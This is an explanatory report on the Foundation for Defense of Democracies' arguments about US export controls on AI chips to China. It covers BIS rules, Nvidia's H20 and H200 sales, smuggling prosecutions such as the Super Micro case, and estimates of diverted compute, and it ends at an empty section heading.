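# The Foundation for Defense of Democracies on AI chip export controls and China

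## FDD and the US controls on AI chips

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) is a research institute in Washington that works on national security and foreign policy. Since 2025 its analysts have regularly argued that China should be able to buy, rent or copy very little American computing hardware. They want the United States to keep China from obtaining advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and they have criticised the Trump administration for loosening the rules. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, wants to sell more of them to China, and the administration has at times agreed.

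### The institute and its lobbying affiliate

FDD began shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It calls itself nonpartisan and says the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations are among those it has advised. It has a China Program and three centres, which cover military and political power, economic and financial power, and cyber and technology innovation.

Most of FDD's writing on chips comes from its China Program, chaired by Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. Craig Singleton is a senior fellow, and Jack Burnham writes most of the short policy briefs. FDD's page on Nvidia, titled *Nvidia*, lists twenty pieces from October 2025 to November 2026, ten of which Burnham wrote or co-wrote. Not every author listed belongs to FDD. Liza Tobin, who wrote with Pottinger in November 2026, had signed a letter that June as a senior fellow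 of the Jamestown Foundation, another Washington institute.

Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, runs the Center on Cyber and Technology Innovation, where Leah Siskind is an AI research fellow. Josh Birenbaum is deputy director of the Center on Economic and Financial Power.

FDD Action is legally separate from FDD. FDD is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so its donors can deduct their gifts, but the law limits how much it may lobby. FDD Action falls under section 501(c)(4), which lets it lobby much more freely but gives its donors no deduction. FDD Action writes in *Advocating for a robust U.S. foreign policy* that it was founded in 2019 and helps congressional offices for free by drafting bills and amendments, endorsing legislation and giving private briefings. The document does not mention FDD or FDD Action's donors.

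FDD Action calls FDD "a related organization" in its tax return for 2024, republished by Siviq, a site for nonprofit filings. FDD Action's board had four voting members, and it counted none as independent. Clifford May, FDD's founder, was president of FDD Action. According to ProPublica's *Fdd Action*, he received $704 in pay from FDD Action that year and about $794,000 from related organisations.

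Related organisations also gave $900,000 of the $1.77 million in contributions that FDD Action received in 2024. Grantable's *FDD Action*, a compilation of tax filings, names FDD as the giver and puts its grants to FDD Action since 2020 at $1.95 million. It lists two other funders for 2024, the Forward Movement Foundation ($500,000) and the Leon Rachel Corp ($100,000). The public copy of the return withholds donors' names. FDD states that it accepts no donations from foreign governments, but its description of itself names no donors. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the return or FDD's description whether any donor has a commercial stake in chip policy.

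In practice, FDD and FDD Action work side by side. FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (June 2026) urged congressional leaders to add five measures to the annual defence bill. Alexandria Paolozzi Moore, FDD Action's senior director of government relations, signed it. Birenbaum, Montgomery, Siskind and Singleton signed separately under their FDD titles, along with people from the Hudson Institute, the Heritage Foundation and other groups. According to a note at the end, the affiliations are only there to identify the signers, so the letter is better evidence of those four people's views than of an FDD position.

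### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its powers cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country.

BIS keeps a list of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and it describes many of them by technical thresholds. A company must apply for an export licence before shipping a listed item to a restricted destination. Depending on the review policy, BIS may start from a presumption of approval, start from a presumption of denial, or judge each application on its merits. A change in review policy can therefore make an almost unsellable chip sellable while it remains on the list. In January 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year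 Update* (2026), the administration moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that exporters met security, testing and production conditions.

Other controls depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign companies and people whose activities BIS considers contrary to US security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to supply them. The list's weakness is that it covers only the parties it names. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Honor, a business that the Chinese technology company Huawei sold to a government consortium in November 2020. BIS had listed Huawei but never listed Honor, and Honor went back to dealing with American suppliers. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this kind of gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the controls to any company at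 least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule within weeks, during trade talks with China.

BIS can also restrict a single company's exports without publishing a rule, by sending it a letter stating that a particular product now needs a licence for a particular destination. The company cannot ship the product there without one, so sales stop if BIS does not act on the application. In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. In May, it sent similar notices to the makers of chip-design software. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS withdrew the software restriction in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets.

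The foreign direct product rule has the longest reach because it applies US controls to goods made abroad if their makers relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS applied it to Huawei in 2020 and to advanced computing in 2022, then extended it to chipmaking equipment in 2024. In a June 2026 case, BIS fined Bosch about $36 million for not obtaining American licences for goods made in Germany. Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries had made sensors and automotive software in plants that depended on equipment derived from US technology. Miller & Chevalier report that Bosch needed the licences because it knew Huawei or its affiliates would use the products.

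Many of these rules apply to a seller only if it knows, or has reason to know, where an item is going and who will use it. A seller deceived by a middleman may therefore have broken no rule.

### Two measures of a chip

AI developers use chips for training and inference. Training creates a model by processing enormous quantities of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code.

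Two measures of a chip are its processing speed, the number of calculations it can do each second, and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data between memory and processor. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares the processor to a very fast worker on an assembly line who stands idle whenever parts arrive late. Engineers call this problem the "memory wall".

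Whether memory speed or processing speed limits a chip first depends on the job. A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each piece. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, a chip that reads 4 terabytes a second can go through them about 57 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 57 pieces of text a second, however fast the processor is. Serving many users at once lets them share each read, which makes processing speed matter again. Training handles many pieces of text together and does far more arithmetic on each weight it fetches, so it depends more on processing speed. Memory speed still matters in training, and CSIS argues that without fast memory, adding more chips to a large training cluster becomes counterproductive.

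The US rules were first based on processing speed. Their main measure, total processing performance, is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The October 2022 controls covered chips that scored 4,800 or more and also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links. In 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density, the score divided by the chip's area. Nvidia then responded with the H20, which has fewer processing cores but keeps fast memory, and which the Congressional Research Service describes as optimised for inference.

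The table below compares the H20 with two stronger Nvidia chips and with Huawei's Ascend 910C. The figures are rounded from the manufacturers' own specifications, and the speeds are for 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,400 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
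| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 | 12,800 | 3.2 |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's arithmetic speed but more than four-fifths of its bandwidth, so whether it seems weak or useful depends on which measure is used. The Ascend 910C is far faster than the H20 at arithmetic but slower at moving data. These figures don't measure how many chips a country can obtain or how well its engineers can link them. CSIS criticizes the 2022 rules on this point, because a developer can make up for weak chips by using many more of them, though this is less efficient.

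### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

The Congressional Research Service and Miller & Chevalier record most of the events up to January 2026.

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.
- October 2023: BIS extends the controls to the A800 and H800.
- November 2023: Nvidia announces the H20 for the Chinese market.
- December 2024: BIS restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and adds 140 companies to the Entity List.
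- 15 January 2025: The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts countries into three tiers for access to AI chips.
- April 2025: BIS requires a licence for H20 sales to China.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approves H20 sales on terms that give the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.
- 30 September 2025: BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule.
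- 10 November 2025: BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that the Commerce Department will allow sales of the H200 to China.
- January 2026: BIS begins case-by-case review of licences for chips of the H200's class.
- 19 March 2026: The Justice Department unseals an indictment over the smuggling of Nvidia chips in Super Micro servers, a case that FDD covered the next day.
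- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries need a licence, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).
- 14 July 2026: Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, tells Congress that H200 exports to China have been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).
- August 2026: China admits its first H200 deliveries under its own import licences, as reported by James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.
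- 24 August 2026: Taiwan charges nine people with smuggling servers that contain Nvidia chips, according to FDD.
- 9 November 2026: BIS prolongs the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).
- 12 November 2026: Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).
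- 16 November 2026: BIS issues a rule on remote access to AI chips in data centres abroad, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026).
- 17 November 2026: Nvidia discloses that it has stopped shipping its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).
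- 19 November 2026: The remote-access rule takes effect and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

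## The dispute over selling Nvidia chips to China

### The H20 and H200 decisions

FDD's analysts objected when the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20 in China, and again when it let the company sell the much more powerful H200 there. In both cases, the government wanted a share of the revenue from the sales.

BIS had stopped H20 sales in April 2025. In July, Trump met Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, at the White House. Nvidia then announced that sales would resume, and its American competitor AMD made a similar announcement. In August, according to press reports, both companies agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that month that the government had expressed an "expectation" of the money but had published no regulation requiring it, Fortune (2025) reported.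 Nvidia warned in a filing that such a request could lead to litigation.

The legal basis for the payments was doubtful. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* points out that the export control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence. The Constitution also forbids taxing exports from the states, though the government could answer that the chips come from factories in Taiwan. It is unclear who could sue, apart from the two companies that had agreed to pay.

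In December 2025 Trump said he would allow H200 sales to "approved customers" if the United States received 25 per cent, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*. This time Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so the government could collect its share as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

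### Why a weakened chip still matters

In FDD's *Reversing Previous Restrictions, Washington Allows NVIDIA To Sell Advanced Chips to China* (2025), Jack Burnham and FDD intern Miles Kershner called the H20 "essential for AI deployment" because of its memory.

The language model in the earlier example has 35 billion weights of 16 bits each, which fill 70 gigabytes. When it writes for a single user, memory speed is the limit. The H200 then produces at most 69 pieces of text a second and the H20 at most 57, so the stronger chip is only a fifth faster. When the model reads a document of 10,000 pieces, it can process them together, so arithmetic speed is the limit. At about two operations per weight for each piece, reading the document takes some 700 trillion operations, which is 4.7 seconds of work for the H20 and 0.7 for the H200. Training resembles reading in that arithmetic speed is the limit.

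The H20's advantage shrinks when many people use the same chip. In this example, its processor becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users, compared with about 206 for the H200. Long conversations make memory matter more again, because the chip has to read each user's earlier text separately. Burnham and Kershner were therefore right that the H20 is useful for inference, but a large service would still gain a lot from the H200.

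Burnham and Kershner made a mistake in the same passage when they compared the H20 with Nvidia's "previously export-compliant H100 line". The H100 never complied with the 2022 controls on sales to China. Chris McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the October 2022 rules banned every AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, and the H100 is the A100's more powerful successor. Burnham and Kershner may have meant the H800, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. The mistake doesn't affect their point about memory, since the H20's memory is faster than the H100's (4.0 terabytes a second against about 3.4).

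### FDD's objections

Burnham and Kershner feared that the H20 would let China bring AI into its armed forces quickly while its own chipmakers caught up. Burnham thought selling the H200 was "an even graver error". In FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), he argued that Chinese firms would get better components immediately and that the deal would set a bad precedent for later negotiations. He wanted BIS to have more capacity for investigations, and he wanted American companies to put allied buyers first.

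In *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (The Free Press, 2025), Matt Pottinger and Liza Tobin, who both worked on China policy in Trump's first term, directly asked the president to halt H20 sales and block any Blackwell chip made for China. They wrote that the revenue share made money from what was meant to be a security restriction.

Pottinger made this argument to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026. His testimony, FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), compares H200 sales to selling China the propulsion systems that keep American submarines quiet. He conceded that China has excellent engineers, plenty of data and cheap electricity, but said chips were the one important input it lacked and saw no reason to supply them. He also expected the sales to hurt American AI developers and cloud providers, because subsidised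 Chinese companies would use the chips to compete with them.

Another witness that day, Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass, opened by telling the committee that denying adversaries advanced compute was a matter of national security. He then said he had copied those words from the Trump administration.

### The case for selling

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The stack is the chips and the software for programming them. Developers who have written their code for Nvidia's tools must rework it to use Huawei's chips, which takes time and money. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, similarly argued that selling as much as possible would keep Nvidia's share of the Chinese market and hold back competitors such as Huawei, according to the Washington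 Post opinion article *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*.

Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported. A month later he blamed Huawei's success on Nvidia's absence, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that he was still defending licensed sales in December, arguing that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market. Supporters of sales also say that Chinese revenue pays for research on the next generation of chips.

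Huang has an obvious financial interest, but people outside Nvidia share some of his concerns. In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, Daniel Castro (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warns that sweeping new restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors. He prefers targeted enforcement.

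### Dependence and self-reliance

In reply to Lutnick, FDD argues that Beijing will not let the dependence last. Pottinger quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said in January 2026 that China imports technology "to catch up better" and eventually take the lead. Pottinger and Tobin pointed to Nortel and Lucent, Western telecoms companies that invested heavily in China and then lost out to Huawei. The comparison is loose, since Nortel had also been through an accounting scandal and a collapse in its market.

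The two sides also disagree about which came first, the controls or China's drive to make its own chips. On an April 2026 briefing call summarised in FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), Craig Singleton of FDD and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said Xi Jinping's push for technological independence predates nearly all the US controls. Pottinger's estimate that the Chinese state had put $145 billion into the industry since 2014 supports their claim, since that spending began eight years before the first broad restrictions on AI chips.

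China was already pursuing self-reliance in semiconductors before the export controls, but the controls seem to have made it try harder. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* reports a dramatic rise in Chinese semiconductor research and investment after they began. According to CSIS, Beijing reportedly put Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC at the centre of a new self-reliance programme in March 2023, five months after the October 2022 rules.

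Lutnick and Sacks could accept all of this and still argue that each Nvidia sale takes a customer from Huawei. Chinese developers have depended on foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* found that over 90 per cent of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. But in 2025 Beijing told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let them have. A government that can do this can also stop dependence from growing beyond what it will tolerate, which is a serious problem for the "addiction" theory.

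### Nvidia chips and the Chinese military

Burnham and Kershner wrote that PLA units had avoided Chinese-made chips because they performed worse, and had bought chips designed by Nvidia, Intel and Xilinx. Pottinger and Tobin cited procurement records, reviewed by Business Insider, in which the PLA sought Nvidia chips for several weapons systems, including robotic dogs.

These records show that the PLA wanted Nvidia products, which is awkward for Nvidia because it had played down the military risk. They are weaker evidence about the H20 and H200, because Pottinger and Tobin do not say which chips the PLA wanted or how many, and an attempt to buy chips may fail. The H20 is a data-centre chip and would not go inside a robotic dog, although engineers could use it to train the software that controls one. Pottinger and Tobin's other example, the guilty plea by Cadence Design Systems, concerns chip-design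 technology that reached Chinese hypersonic missile research.

It is easier to show how the chips could help China's military indirectly. In FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), Burnham noted that Beijing had reportedly let Alibaba buy H200s, and that the Pentagon had identified Alibaba as a Chinese military company in June 2026. The armed forces can also use models that such a company trains for civilian customers. The PLA has already put DeepSeek's models into its hospitals' systems, according to Burnham.

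Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that his agency had screened the H200 buyers, refused some orders and made inspections a condition of sale. Burnham replied that Kessler had not said whether any inspections had taken place. Inspectors could also confirm that a chip was still in its rack without learning what its owner was using it for. Burnham warned that the PLA may use each chip directly, but he gave no example involving an H200.

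### Revenue while chips are scarce

According to McGuire, China supplied 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If Nvidia could not sell those chips elsewhere, losing the Chinese market would leave it less money for research. FDD's analysts answer that other customers are waiting. Pottinger and Tobin argued that making H20s for China could reduce the supply of chips for Americans, and Singleton and Fedasiuk said that the number of chips Nvidia could get made limited its revenue.

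Nvidia's own statements largely support them. According to TrendForce, Kress said in November 2025 that cloud capacity had sold out and that Nvidia's installed chips, including older generations, were fully used. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that by August 2026 the company was forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, even though its first H200s had shipped there. Nvidia could evidently plan its business without the Chinese market.

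That answers the argument about research money while the shortage lasts. It is a weaker answer to Huang's and Castro's longer-term worry that Huawei will use a captive home market to grow into a competitor elsewhere. The faster Huawei can improve, the more serious that worry is.

### How far behind is Huawei?

In November 2025 Huang told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race, then said instead that China was "nanoseconds behind". Pottinger's rebuttal relied on McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, who estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. FDD Action used the same numbers a week later, so its endorsement is not independent support for McGuire's estimate.

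The size of Nvidia's lead depends on which chips are compared. Nvidia's B200 has less than three times the processing score of Huawei's Ascend 910C. McGuire got a figure of five times by comparing each company's best product, which for Nvidia was by then a later Blackwell model. Huawei's published plans support the claim that the gap is growing, because its Ascend 950 chips for 2026 score lower than the 910C.

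Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. McGuire cited a Commerce Department estimate of 200,000 Chinese AI chips for 2025 and other estimates of up to 400,000, against four to five million from Nvidia. Singleton and Fedasiuk credited Huawei with 800,000, a number McGuire had used only as a deliberately generous assumption. Some of Huawei's supply also came from outside China. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had illicitly made nearly three million of the silicon pieces that go into Huawei's Ascend chips.

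Chinese developers have described the same shortage. Lin Junyang of Alibaba said in January 2026 that the chance of the world's leading AI company being Chinese within five years was at most 20 per cent. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said "the gap may not be narrowing". They may have had a motive to stress the problem while their government was deciding whether to allow imports of the H200, but they also know the constraints firsthand.

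FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) endorses a bill to let Congress review chip sales. It says that if China received three million H200s in 2026, it would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This estimate is also McGuire's, and his assumptions make it possible to check.

Three million H200s, with a processing score of 15,800 each, would total about 47 billion points. McGuire's generous forecast has China making a million Ascend 910Cs and a million Ascend 950s in 2026, then four million 950s in 2027. Huawei's specifications imply a score of about 8,000 for the 950, so China's output would total 21 billion points in 2026 and 32 billion in 2027. The H200s would exceed either year's output, as McGuire says, but not the combined total of 53 billion. On his middle forecast, with half as many Chinese chips, they would exceed the combined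 total as well. The scores probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, since DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C delivered only 60 per cent of the H100's performance in practice.

The arithmetic is sound, but the three million figure was an assumption about how many chips Nvidia would ship. Each approved Chinese buyer's US licence reportedly covers up to 100,000 H200s, most of which must stay outside the mainland, according to James. Thirty companies would have to buy their full allowance to reach three million. One company's full allowance would equal about 8 per cent of McGuire's generous forecast for Chinese production in 2026.

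### Few shipments, and two explanations

Beijing was wary of the American offer from the start. Soon after Trump approved the H20, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to question it about the chip's safety, then discouraged companies from buying it. McGuire thought this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get a better chip. If so, it worked in December 2025, when Washington offered the H200, but Beijing delayed purchases of that chip too. By May 2026 Nvidia had US licences but no revenue from them. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that in July Washington was licensing more buyers while deliveries remained negligible. Kessler spoke of "very few shipments".

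ByteDance and Tencent received H200s in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. Nvidia stopped the sales in November, after Huang resigned. He was reinstated within two weeks, which angered many in Congress, according to PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress as lawmakers move forward* (2026). At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said "that door must be slammed shut", referring to advanced chips going to China, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

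Burnham had noticed China's reluctance early. In November 2025 he and Duncan Lazarow wrote for FDD about a Chinese ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres, which they took as a sign of confidence in domestic suppliers. In December he wrote that Beijing was gaining leverage "without wanting the technology". This is in tension with his warning in July, when he called the H20 a much-needed boost. If China does not want the chips, selling them should be less dangerous than he had warned.

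In his July 2026 brief, Burnham offers a way to reconcile the two. He argues that Beijing admits some H200s to relieve its most strained companies and will stop once Chinese chips can replace them. In his view, the purchases give China time without creating lasting dependence. In August, Beijing approved imports case by case instead of opening the market. That fits his argument better than the addiction theory, which requires Chinese companies to buy freely for years.

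But rationing also limits the harm. A few thousand chips cannot have the effect McGuire expected from three million, and Burnham does not estimate how much time the actual shipments gained. His argument is also hard to disprove, because he can interpret a refusal to buy as a sign of growing strength and a purchase as a stopgap. It would be more informative to see whether companies that receive H200s cut their orders from Huawei. If they do, that would support Huang's point about Huawei losing customers, but if they buy everything both suppliers can offer, the imports add to China's computing power, as FDD fears.

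The low numbers do not show that unrestricted sales would be safe, either. They were low partly because BIS screened buyers and turned down some orders, which is the kind of control that FDD wants to tighten.

Singleton said on the April 2026 call that Congress should not expect the controls to be perfect and should judge them by whether they create "strategic friction for Beijing and strategic time ..." CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* similarly concludes that controls can at best slow China's efforts. By Singleton's standard, a large H200 trade would be a clear loss, because it would ease the shortage that Chinese developers complain about most. The small trade of 2026 is harder to judge, because he did not say how much delay would justify the cost to American companies.

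## Smuggling, overseas buyers and the AI Diffusion Rule

Chinese companies have obtained far more American computing power indirectly than through the small licensed trade in H200s. Smugglers buy chips for a declared user in another country and reroute them to China, a practice known as diversion. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy chips and run them in data centres outside China. Other Chinese companies rent chips abroad and use them over a network, which is called remote access. Smuggling is a crime under US law, but whether the purchases and rentals needed a licence depended on rules that changed in 2025 and 2026.

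### The Super Micro case

The largest smuggling case so far involves Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro shipped the servers to Taiwan and then on to the buyer. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, while false documents led Super Micro to believe the buyer was keeping them. The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of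 servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of nonworking dummy servers to pass a Super Micro audit in August 2025. They later reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, called the company "a victim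 of the elaborate schemes", according to Fortune (2026).

Jack Burnham covered the case for FDD the day after the indictment, in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), but got several details wrong. He put the April and May shipments at $150 million instead of $510 million. He placed the dummy servers in American warehouses, but the Justice Department describes a warehouse rented by the Southeast Asian buyer. He also described the charges as primarily customs violations, which he took as a sign of a gap in the law. The most serious charge is conspiracy to violate the export control statute, which carries up to 20 years in prison, while the other two carry up to five years each.

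### Other prosecutions

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that bought H100s and H200s inside the United States. The Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty that October. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors charged two other men. Workers for one allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand, "SANDKYAN". The other ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company.

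Taiwan charged nine people on 24 August 2026, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees. Prosecutors said that 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, and that another 56 never left Taiwan. The Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia promised to work with the authorities and that Super Micro said its cooperation had led to its employees' arrests. Susan Soh and Noah Munk, writing for FDD, saw the case as a promising sign for enforcement by allies.

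### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved chips into China with the combined arithmetic speed of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

Epoch reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first started with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which totalled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced that total to account for false reports and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sold and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, which gave 700,000.

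The least certain number is the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. At 10 per cent, the same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling as at 80 per cent. Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, also make up about nine-tenths of the total from known cases. To reflect its uncertainty about them, Epoch counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case and allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

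Trade and procurement records show much smaller quantities, but they give more detail about the buyers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total. It thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher, because it could count only chips that were named in the documents.

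### What FDD concludes from the smuggling

Burnham called the Super Micro case "a clear failure of industry self-policing". The allegations partly support him, since people inside the company arranged the orders and used dummy servers to deceive its compliance staff. But they allegedly used the same dummy servers on federal inspectors, so handing the checks to the government would not have been enough. The Taiwanese case is better evidence for his view, because sales of more than eight such servers required company staff to visit the customer, and prosecutors say the Nvidia manager was the key figure in releasing the chips.

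He wants Congress to require sellers to investigate their customers more thoroughly and to limit Chinese firms' access to AI chips wherever they are. Currently, a Chinese company in the United States can buy chips that it could not legally send to China. McGuire (2026) describes the same gap in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, using the example of Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Suppliers can sell to Aivres without a licence.

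Burnham also thinks BIS has too few people. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), he compared the $2.5 billion at stake in the Super Micro case with the $122 million the government spent policing export controls in 2025. The comparison is loose, because the value of smuggled goods does not determine what it costs to catch smugglers.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives him firmer support. It found that BIS had not done enough to enforce the controls on China and Hong Kong. Officers carry out checks after arrival on less than 1 per cent of the items exported there each year, and managers had not ensured that the checks they ordered took place. However, the auditors recommended better monitoring and quality control, so they attributed at least part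 of the problem to management. Their audit also covered goods sent to China and Hong Kong, while the largest smuggling cases ran through other countries.

FDD also has to explain why the controls are worth keeping when so many chips are smuggled past them. Singleton (2025) argued in a letter to the Wall Street Journal that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular lots without a warranty, which makes them unsuitable for training large models. He wrote that controls "raise costs, stretch timelines and cap scale" when the government enforces them. Others see the smuggling as evidence that the controls have failed. Kozlowskyj (2026) wrote in *AI Chip Smuggling* that smugglers had systematically evaded them since 2022.

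Prices support Singleton's view. Epoch reports that smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and nobody would pay that if chips were easy to get. He is less convincing about quantity. His description fits the sellers that reporters found in 2024, many of whom sold dozens of chips a month, but not $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks, or the single dealer who reportedly sold almost $400 million worth in mid-2025. The controls seem to have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, but they have not kept smuggling small.

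The phrase "when enforced" leaves open how much enforcement is achievable. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares today's controls with those of CoCom, the body through which Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. It did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. The study also warns that export control regimes tend to expand, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. This is a problem for Burnham because his remedies would give an overstretched agency more to police.

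### The AI Diffusion Rule and FDD's alternative

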